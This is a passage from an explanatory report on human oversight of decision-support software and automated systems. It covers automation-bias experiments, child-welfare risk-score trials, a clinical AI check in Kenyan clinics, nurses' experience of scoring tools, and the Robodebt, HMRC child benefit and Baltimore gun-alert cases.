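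| 52 (right) | 70 | 61 (wrong) | From 2 points to 11 |

Across the two images, the average error falls from 11 points to 9, but the number of correct estimates falls from one to none. An organisation that measured only the average would conclude that the AI helped. If a test requires a minimum percentage of tumour cells, the AI could still make the second patient's result worse.

Moving halfway toward another estimate is often reasonable, because the average of two independent and equally reliable estimates tends to be closer to the truth than either. But the experts could not tell which AI estimates deserved less weight.

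### When a person and software do better together

Organisations often leave the final decision to a person because they expect a person and an AI together to do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this in a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

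The average covers very different results. The combination tended to beat both people and the AI when people were better than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on recognising birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

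A simple calculation helps to explain this. Let *a* be the software's accuracy, *r* the share of its correct recommendations that the worker wrongly rejects, and *c* the share of its wrong recommendations that the worker corrects. Then:

accuracy together = a − a·r + (1 − a)·c

The worker improves on the software only if (1 − a)·c is larger than a·r. With software that is right 90 per cent of the time, the worker must therefore correct wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects correct ones. Suppose she corrects half of the wrong recommendations and rejects a tenth of the correct ones:

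| Software alone | Correct advice rejected, per 100 cases | Wrong advice corrected, per 100 cases | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 20 | 74% |
| 80% | 8 | 10 | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 5 | 86% |

The worker is equally good at telling right from wrong advice in all three rows. With the most accurate software, she has so few errors to correct that she introduces more than she fixes. The organisation should not necessarily remove her, because the calculation counts all errors as equal and the five she corrects might be the dangerous ones.

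The comparison with the better of the two is also not always relevant. If a clinic's manager will make the decision in any case, the clinic needs to know whether she decides better with the tool than without it, and on average people in the experiments did. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly in tasks where people made decisions, and more promising results where they created something, such as text. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly tested older systems than today's agents. If newer software is more accurate, the calculation suggests that workers will find it harder to improve its output by reviewing it.

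### Causes of automation bias

One proposed cause of automation bias is the effort of checking. Suppose the clinic manager receives 20 findings a week and needs half an hour to check each, or ten hours in total. If two are wrong and she catches both, she has spent five hours per mistake. She may reasonably decide that most checks are not worth it, especially if acting on a finding is cheap. If 15 are wrong, she spends only 40 minutes per mistake, and checking is clearly worthwhile. But she can't know roughly how many are wrong until she has checked a good number of them.

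Research on other kinds of work also suggests that checking takes a lot of effort. Hugie and colleagues cite a study in which 21 programmers spent 22.4 per cent of their time thinking about and verifying an AI assistant's suggestions. People had long associated automation bias with multitasking, but researchers have also found it in people doing a single task, possibly because the output is hard to verify.

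The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes the problem worse by leaving less time to check. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for half of the images and found that experts did not abandon correct judgements more often, but that their estimates were further from the truth when they did abandon them. The experts also relied more on the AI under time pressure. Of two earlier studies outside pathology, one found that people relied more on automation when short of time and the other found that they relied less. A hurried person may accept the advice without checking it, or may ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

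In the pathology experiment, people who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, as did those with more professional experience. But people who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. This may be because people feel surer of a judgement when a second source seems to support it, even if that source is wrong. Hugie and colleagues report that the pathology experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that agreed with their own initial errors. This would be a problem for the clinic manager if she already suspected the parking.

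Another proposed reason people miss faults is that a fluent explanation sounds like evidence. Hugie and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The beginners who made charts with ChatGPT said they trusted the charts partly because they seemed clear, including charts with design flaws they had not recognised.

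Another study that Hugie and colleagues cite, however, found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy enough to be worth the effort. In the nursing experiment, the software's notes on the patient data made little difference either way. Rayo said their effect was "roundly overwhelmed" by the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, and this suggests that a bare number can be as persuasive as an explanation.

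Seeing an answer may also discourage people from admitting that they do not know. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments from July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. Some also saw an AI's suggestion, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. These participants said "I don't know" much less often. They were about a third as accurate as people without the suggestion, and nearly twice as confident. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Because the suggestions were always wrong, the experiments exaggerate the damage a normal tool would do, but they show that people did not treat the advice as one uncertain opinion among others.

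Virk and Liu found that their participants noticed errors in what the AI had written more often than steps or variables it had omitted. None of these causes fully explains why people miss omissions. A reader can check a wrong statement against what she knows, but to notice an omission she has to think of the missing item unprompted. If an analysis attributes the missed appointments to parking, the clinic manager will think about parking and may judge that part well, but she will have no reason to think of the reminder calls that stopped in March.

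## Trials and records of tools in daily use

Most of the experiments in which people missed faults lasted a few hours and used cases that researchers had prepared. People who use a tool every day can ask colleagues, open files and learn over time where the tool goes wrong, but they also have a queue of work and a supervisor. Workplace trials can show whether a tool improves results under these conditions, because researchers randomly assign it to workers or cases. An organisation's records cover more cases and longer periods, but other changes in the same months can look like effects of the tool. Staff can describe things that no record contains, such as fear of being blamed for overriding the tool, though their accounts can't show whether they or the tool were right.

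### A trial in child protection

The best evidence that a risk score can help the people it describes comes from a large county in Colorado. When someone reports that a child may be abused or neglected, a team of about five social workers reads the report, looks up the family's history and decides whether to send an investigator. The teams investigate about 30 per cent of reports. Grimon and Mills tested whether the teams chose better which reports to investigate when they had a score from 1 to 20 that ranks children by their predicted chance of entering foster care within two years.

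The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group in New Zealand, built the tool from about 500,000 past records. Its AUC is 0.76. It relies mainly on records of the family's earlier contact with the agency, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves. It doesn't use the new allegation.

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. Teams could see the scores for a randomly chosen group of households, and each household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams wrote down at least 73 per cent of the scores they could see, although nobody penalised them for ignoring a score. Grimon and Mills counted the children's visits to any hospital in the state, starting 30 days after the report.

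| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, or about 34 admissions per 1,000 children. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent, so chance could just about explain the result. All six measures fell, but no single fall was statistically significant. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent, because one visit can count under several of them.

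Grimon and Mills rely mainly on an index that averages the six measures. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not how to combine them. Other methods of combining them gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10. They had not planned to look for the most striking result, a 60 per cent fall in the number of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index.

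An accidental comparison supports the idea that the scores made the difference. For 11 per cent of the children assigned to the tool, workers tried to see the score but the system was down. These children fared about the same as the group without the tool.

The Princeton Center for Health and Wellbeing funded the trial. The study is not fully independent of the tool's makers, because the lead developer, Rhema Vaithianathan, also co-leads the research programme that includes the study. But the hospital records came from outside the child protection agency, and the developers had no access to them when they built the tool. This is a considerable strength, because agencies in this field usually judge a tool by their own staff's later decisions.

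### How the scores helped teams that did not follow them

The teams investigated roughly the same share of children at every score, with or without the tool, and the total number of investigations did not change. However, they seem to have picked different children when they had the tool.

Suppose ten reported children have a score of 20 and the team can investigate three of them. Without the tool, it picks the three whose reports sound worst. With the tool, the team reads the family histories more closely because the scores are high, and notices that a parent in a case whose report sounded less serious has just stopped treatment for addiction. It investigates that child instead of one of the original three. The team still investigates three of the ten, so a chart of decisions against scores would look the same.

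The results fit this explanation. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had used the tool. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, but since no investigator visited these children in either group, it suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators, who were not told the scores, also found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited in the group with the tool, compared with 6 per cent in the group without it.

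With the tool, the teams' written notes also mentioned siblings or custody arrangements more often, by about 4 percentage points, and used more words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that workers with the score didn't have to summarise a long, disorganised history themselves, so they could spend more time asking how the new allegation fitted into it. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. However, the trial can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded the teams to think about family history.

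The agency had planned for staff to have information that the tool lacked. Training used examples in which following the score would be wrong. In one, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. In another, a child with a long history would get a high score even if the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse. The workers therefore knew what kind of context was missing before they saw any score, unlike the clinic manager with her sentence about parking.

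The scores may also have corrected a bias in the teams' decisions. Without the tool, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, while the rates were similar with the tool. The size of this change is very uncertain because only 170 of the children were Black and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23 children. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in health differences between groups. Grimon and Mills later traced that result to how a statistical command had handled their data, and the corrected estimate could be due to chance.

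### Whether the tool would do better alone

If the score predicts harm well, an agency might ask why it needs the team. State law did not allow the tool to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if it had picked the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They first took the children whose teams had no access to the tool and compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made.

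| | Tool would investigate | Tool would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Use the actual outcome | Use the actual outcome, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Workers did not investigate | Improve the actual outcome by an assumed benefit | Use the actual outcome |

This calculation heavily favours the tool because, where the tool and the workers disagree, it assumes that the tool's investigations help children and the workers' do nothing. Even so, if the assumed benefit of an investigation was realistic, children whose teams had used the tool did slightly better than in this best case for the tool alone. The paper's claim that people and tool together would outperform automation is plausible, but on children's health it rests on this difference, which was small enough to be due to chance.

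A less drastic rule would require teams to investigate every child with a very high score. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. Teams using the tool had apparently already found most of the children that such a rule would catch.

Relying on the tool alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers investigated without it. Grimon and Mills found no sign that these extra investigations would have made the children safer.

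In laboratory experiments, people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Unlike most participants in those experiments, the Colorado teams had information that they knew the software lacked.

### Caseworkers who explained the score away

Outcome statistics don't record what people say when they see a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, which used an earlier tool from the same developers. The meetings covered 207 reports. Teams in a randomly chosen subset could see the score.

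Caseworkers spent about 12 minutes on each report. When the score agreed with their view, they never questioned it, but said something like "sounds about right" and moved on.

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the teams. One team that was unsure whether to investigate found a score of 8, which did not help. A caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who later entered care, but the teams discussed only the score. Workers in the larger county also discussed only the score. There, a score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance of foster care, less than a third of the 48 per cent chance at the top score of 20.

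When a score contradicted the team, caseworkers usually looked for a reason why the tool was wrong:

- It gave too much weight to old events. One team decided against investigating a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns.
- It overreacted to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, whether or not the child was in danger.
- It lacked context. In one case, caseworkers thought the score reflected allegations against a biological parent, although the child was staying with a new step-parent.

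Some of these objections were sound, because the tool did ignore the current report. Others were guesses, such as when several caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. The training had lasted three hours, and some caseworkers admitted they had not read the materials. The larger problem is that the caseworkers applied their doubts selectively. If a score is unreliable because it depends on old records, it is just as unreliable when it agrees with the team.

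Only two teams changed their decision because of a score. One had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. The other had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical relationship between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), which they take as further evidence that the scores had little influence.

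The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because Grimon and Mills also found almost no relationship between scores and investigations, yet the children in their trial appear to have benefited. But the transcripts do show that caseworkers in Douglas County rarely changed their minds.

The timing of the score may explain part of the contrast. In Douglas County, the team discussed the case and reached a view before looking at the score. In the larger county, someone read out the score after the allegation and before the main discussion. Seeing the score early may prompt a team to ask questions, rather than only letting it check a conclusion it has already reached. Neither study tested this, and other explanations are possible. The Douglas County recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, when few people knew how it worked, and the caseworkers knew researchers were filming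 them.

### Results from other child protection agencies

Enough child protection agencies use risk scores that researchers can compare several of them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 survey in which 26 American states had considered predictive tools and 11 were using them.

A second trial had different results. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly gave supervisors in Northampton County a score alongside the usual records, for 4,752 children over 14 months. The supervisors did act on high scores. More of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial differences.

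The fall in later reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than a fall in hospital visits. Reports might fall simply because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting. In the Colorado trial, repeat reports barely changed even though hospital visits fell, and Grimon and Mills consider repeat reports a poor measure of how children are doing. If the Northampton score predicts foster care, as the Colorado one does, the extra placements would also make its predictions look more accurate.

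*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States where, because of a software limitation, the agency's computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. This let the researchers compare how decisions changed in the mornings with how they changed in the afternoons, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Anything that affected both sessions, such as the pandemic, should cancel out.

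Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive form of investigation. Their decisions on higher-risk reports did not change. The effects were small and faded after the first months, so a short trial of a new tool might overstate its lasting influence. It is unclear whether the benefits in the Colorado trial also faded. They were similar for children who entered in the first three-quarters of the period and absent for those who entered in the last quarter, but there was little time to observe the last group. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so Haim and Vaithianathan had some reason to hope for larger effects than they report.

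*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) used the widest set of records, comparing 121 counties in eight states. It found that confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1 per cent after agencies adopted risk-scoring tools, mainly among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children. Because caseworkers decide whether to confirm maltreatment, the fall could mean that fewer children were harmed or that caseworkers had become more reluctant to confirm harm. Hospital records, like those in the Colorado trial, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

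These studies give little support to the fear that caseworkers will do whatever a score suggests. They also don't support expecting the same benefit everywhere, because agencies with similar tools differ in who sees the score, when they see it, and what they are allowed to do about it.

### A safety check for clinicians in Kenya

In all these agencies, a person decides whether to accept the software's output. Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, instead uses software to check clinicians' work. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read a clinician's notes during the visit and flag possible mistakes in diagnosis or treatment.

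*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains how the company arrived at this design. The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Since January 2025 the tool has run in the background and checked the notes at set points, for example once the clinician has recorded the patient's history and examination, so clinicians no longer have to suspect a problem to get help with it.

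OpenAI and Penda published the first large study of the new version in July 2025, covering nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool. OpenAI and Penda both had an interest in a good result, and fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients.

A later trial, sponsored by the global health charity PATH, looked at the patients themselves. Researchers at the University of Birmingham carried it out with support from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, according to the university's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat most of the clinics' patients, to work with or without the tool. The 52 with the tool and the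 51 without it used the same record system, according to ReachMD, a medical education service. Together they treated 9,691 patients at 16 clinics.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, as graded by doctors | Better with the tool |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
| Hospital admissions and deaths | Similar in both groups |
| 1,000 high-severity alerts, as judged by experts | More than 90% safe and appropriate |
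| Serious harm linked to the tool | None |

The figures on failures and alerts come from a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Michigan Public (2026) instead reports a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The two results may come from different calculations. For example, the researchers may have adjusted the second for differences between clinicians. Either way, the trial did not show that patients recovered more often.

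The study also did not show that the tool makes no difference to treatment failures. With about 4,850 patients in each group, the raw percentages are consistent with anything from a fifth fewer failures to over a third more. The true range is wider because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and a co-author of the study, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care". Michigan Public reported that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

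The improved grades are good evidence that clinicians did something differently. Six Kenyan family doctors graded the notes without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. However, they could see only what the clinicians had written, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may make their decisions look better than they were. The check costs 4 cents a patient, so even a small benefit would justify it, and the trial found no harm.

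The design also avoids some of the problems seen in the laboratory, because the clinician examines the patient and writes down a view before the tool comments, and can then compare the two. She must still recognise incorrect alerts, which could make up as many as about one in ten of the most serious ones.

### Experience in grocery delivery

Most frontline recommendations concern smaller matters than a child's safety or a patient's diagnosis. At Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, self-employed shoppers collect customers' orders in stores. Researchers gave a random group of them an AI guide that recommends a route through the store and shows where each product should be. The trial involved nearly 6,000 shoppers at about 160 stores, according to *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, the association that published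 the study.

Shoppers with the guide picked items 3.29 per cent faster and were 3.16 per cent more productive. Their refund rate fell by 3.83 per cent. These gains are modest. If customers had asked for refunds on 50 of every 1,000 orders, the guide would have prevented about two of those requests. The largest change was in flexibility, since shoppers with the guide worked across different stores 32.5 per cent more.

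Less experienced shoppers relied on the guide more but did not consistently do better with it. Experienced shoppers gained more, particularly on complicated orders and at busy times. The researchers conclude that workers need enough experience to know when to trust the guide.

That conclusion is less secure than the average effects because the researchers could randomly assign the guide but not experience. Shoppers who stay in the job may be quicker, more careful or better suited to the work than those who leave, and they might have benefited more from the guide even on their first day. One of the researchers, Benjamin Knight, works for Maplebear, the company that operates Instacart. The press release does not mention a funder.

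Shoppers also find out almost immediately whether the guide is right. If it sends them to aisle 7 for rice and there is none, they lose a minute and know the guide was wrong. After a few hundred orders, they should know fairly well which recommendations to doubt. The clinic manager rarely gets such feedback on a finding like the one about parking. Experience with a tool probably helps most in jobs where mistakes show up quickly.

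### A sepsis alert and its second version

Some tools reach thousands of workers before anyone outside the company that makes them has tested them thoroughly. Hospitals across the United States adopted a model, included in Epic's electronic record systems, that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that later evaluations found the model substantially less accurate than Epic had claimed.

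Epic disputes that the model failed. The company says that studies in clinical settings found that it improved patients' outcomes, and it has since replaced the model with a second version that it claims performs better. Criticism of the first version may not apply to the second, but Epic overstated the first version's performance, so hospitals have reason to doubt its claim about the second.

The two sides may also be measuring different things. In an external validation, researchers run a model on records from a hospital whose data was not used to build it, and count how often its alerts were right. This shows how many false alarms the nurses would have received, but is a poor guide to whether patients benefit. If an alert sounds an hour after a doctor has diagnosed sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the researchers count it as correct, although it did not help the patient. And if staff act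 on an early alert in time to prevent sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records, much as the blood-pressure warnings seemed to overestimate the risk.

A hospital would therefore need a trial to learn whether the alert helps patients. The trial should also measure any harm the alerts do. Every false alarm takes a nurse away from another patient, and there may be many false alarms because sepsis is uncommon.

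The magazine of National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, reports that nurses complain of spending valuable time responding to false warnings of conditions such as sepsis. The magazine does not report how many patients the alerts have helped, and accuracy figures do not measure this either.

### What staff report about context and pressure

The same magazine gives an example of missing context that accuracy tests would probably not find. Some hospitals set staffing levels using software that scores how much care each patient needs. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse in San Francisco, says she teaches patients about their condition from admission onwards, but the software gives her credit for this only when a patient is about to be discharged. Her patients therefore appear to need less of her time than they do, and the ward may get fewer nurses.

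Such mismatches seem to be common. In National Nurses United's survey report *Risky Business*, about half of the nurses said their workplace used algorithms to judge how ill patients were or how much care they needed. About two-thirds said the computer's rating did not match their own assessment. The survey does not establish whether the nurses or the software were right. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

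Nurses are better placed to report what the software lets them do. In the union's survey, 29 per cent said they could not override the system when they disagreed with it. Advisory Board (2024), a healthcare research company, reports that 40 per cent of nurses in hospitals that used automated systems to predict patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. This figure is probably from the same survey. Some nurses may not have known how to change the scores, but that would make little difference during a night shift.

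*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, adds detail from focus groups with nurses. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose shift combines several real nurses' experiences. She has spent a week trying to find someone who can override the scheduling software, which has given her a shift she asked not to work. She also corrects errors in AI-written summaries and answers alerts from a remote nurse she has never met. During one night she deals with at least eight kinds of AI. Because Susan is a composite, her story can't show how often nurses have nights like this. The institute is also a long-standing critic of technology companies. But focus groups can reveal problems that surveys don't cover, and a trial of any single tool wouldn't measure the combined burden of eight on one nurse.

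Wells and Park also report that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without saying who is responsible when one makes a mistake. This could push a nurse to follow a tool she doesn't trust, because she can blame the tool if the patient gets worse, whereas overriding it would clearly have been her own decision. The Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to use risk tools they doubted seem to have reasoned similarly.

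The transcripts from Douglas County contain a rare record of this kind of pressure. One team had decided against an investigation, then saw a high score and worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision "because of the score". Nobody had told the caseworkers to follow the score, and the county's training stressed that it did not require any particular action.

Caseworkers may also have to do extra work to keep a tool running. Saxena and Guha spent two years observing a child welfare agency, where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into several algorithms. When the results disrupted their decisions or the agency's procedures, the caseworkers had to repair the damage themselves, with no extra time. One simple tool, built around the caseworkers' own approach to childhood trauma, led to better outcomes for families, but the agency had to invest heavily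 in training and support for it.

Pressure to comply also affects what an organisation can learn from its records. If staff can't override a tool, or are afraid to, they will almost always accept its recommendations, and a manager reading the log could easily take this as a sign that they trust the tool, or even that it is accurate. In the Colorado trial, workers could ignore the score without penalty, so their decisions gave some indication of how useful they found it. A hospital where four in ten nurses can't change a score would learn much less from a similar log.

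## Inquiries into harmful decisions, and how one error reaches many people

If staff cannot override a tool, its log may look normal for years while the tool does harm. Outside investigators can sometimes find out more because they can demand documents and question the people involved. The royal commission on Australia's Robodebt scheme obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

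### Averaged incomes in Australia

From about 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme's main calculation was a division simple enough to do by hand, and the scheme did not use AI.

The welfare department matched people's past benefit payments with their tax records. If someone's income differed between the two, that person had to go online to explain the difference. According to Self-Employed Australia, which reposted part of the commission's text, the department then divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights under review if the person did not respond, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure.

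This matters because the benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, not over the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights and claims a benefit in the other 13, when she earns nothing. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Using her actual income | Using her averaged income |
|---|---|---|
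| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe A$5,850, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Such errors do not cancel out across many people. Someone who claims only while out of work earns nothing during the claim, so averaging can only overstate their earnings for that period.

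Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but The Conversation cites official figures for 2014 in which about 53 per cent of Australian casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. It also quotes a former student who worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a study allowance, and whose earnings the department had averaged over the whole year. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, told ANU Reporter that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. The method therefore failed for people the law had encouraged to take irregular jobs.

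The data did not show when people had earned the money. Payslips would have shown this, and staff could have asked employers for them. But according to Austaxpolicy, the scheme reduced human investigation of the discrepancies and left recipients to explain them. Someone who had moved house, lost old payslips or did not understand the letter could receive a debt without anyone at the department looking for evidence.

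Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Several oversight agencies also held inquiries, and Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method on everyone else.

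According to APRA (2024), the commission's final report found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act. SBS reports that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In 2020 the government said it would refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. Witnesses at the commission included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

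### Child benefit and missing return journeys

In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families. It had used Home Office travel records to find claimants with a departure but no return, and inferred that they had emigrated. Parents can normally keep the benefit during a stay abroad of up to eight weeks.

Many of these families still lived in the UK but had come home by a route the records did not cover. People in Northern Ireland often fly back to Dublin and drive north across a border with no routine passport checks. Other families had booked a flight but never boarded it. The Guardian and The Detail, a news site in Belfast, reported the first such cases in October 2025.

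Even a small gap in the records can produce many wrong suspensions, because far more people take holidays than emigrate. Suppose a million claimants travel abroad in a year and 10,000 of them stay there. If the records miss 1 per cent of the other 990,000 returning, the software flags 9,900 claimants who came home along with the 10,000 who did not. Nearly half the suspensions would be wrong, even though the records include 99 per cent of returns.

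HMRC already had information that could have prevented many of these mistakes. A parent who still receives wages from a British employer has probably not emigrated, and HMRC collects tax on those wages. HMRC dropped a check against payroll records when it expanded the programme, and restored the check after the errors became public. In the meantime, families whose payments had already stopped received letters asking them to prove that they lived in the UK.

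Most of what the public knows about this case comes from journalists and from HMRC's replies to them and to Parliament. HMRC's reasons for leaving out the payroll check are therefore less clear than the history of Robodebt, where a commissioner could question officials under oath.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County, in the American state of Maryland, uses software from a company called Omnilert to look for guns in images from school cameras. On 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School who was waiting outside with friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

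| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police officer who works with the schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

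Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the alert and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. The company instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Either way, the software had only an image of a hand and an object, and could not check what the object was.

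People had two chances to correct the software's error. Omnilert's staff looked at the image first, thought it closely resembled a gun and passed it on, according to a company statement in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The district's reviewers then correctly overrode the software within two minutes, as the procedure intended, but this did not prevent the armed response.

The cancellation failed because the principal did not see it. She had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone who did this could easily overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact the safety staff and speaking to police. The district says principals receive alerts for awareness only, but nothing prevented her from reporting one to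 a police officer.

The other recipients did not prevent the response either. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Each additional recipient added risk, because that person could start a response without knowing what the reviewers had decided. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that training take place twice a year. Officials said that principals had been trained before the system went live, but there were no attendance logs to confirm it.

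More training may help, but an app that shows at a glance that reviewers have cancelled an alert would address the problem more directly. Even a trained principal could miss a text message while looking at an enlarged picture of what seems to be an armed student.

The report also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it detects objects and not race or gender. Its errors could still affect some groups more than others for other reasons, as happened with the cost-prediction tool that underestimated the needs of Black patients. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have contacted police if the students had been white, which the report's conclusion about the software does not answer.

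### What the students allege

Four students sued the school system, the police and Omnilert on 17 November 2026. No court has ruled on their claims, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

Their complaint alleges that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it, and sent a screenshot to the school's police officer. Their lawyer told reporters that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The inspector general says she did not know about the cancellation. If the lawyer is right, the principal rejected a specialist's judgement. But if she never received that judgement in a form she noticed, as the inspector general's account implies, telling her to trust the reviewers more would not have changed what she did.

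Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* adds that the principal's text reportedly described the object as "maybe not" a gun. The officers who arrived were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. If both details are accurate, her doubt was left out at some point between her text and the police radio call.

The complaint also alleges that the alert carried a 90 per cent confidence rating. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's alerts had required a call to the police. The two figures may measure different things, because the rating could refer to how closely the object resembles a gun. An alert can also be correct and need no response, such as when a camera spots a police officer's weapon. But a principal who reads "90 per cent" could reasonably take it as the chance that a student is armed. On the district's record, that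 chance was far lower.

### Separate errors and shared errors

The Baltimore County incident affected four students at one school, while Robodebt produced hundreds of thousands of debts. When many sites share a formula or model, the same error can occur at all of them. Statisticians call such errors correlated.

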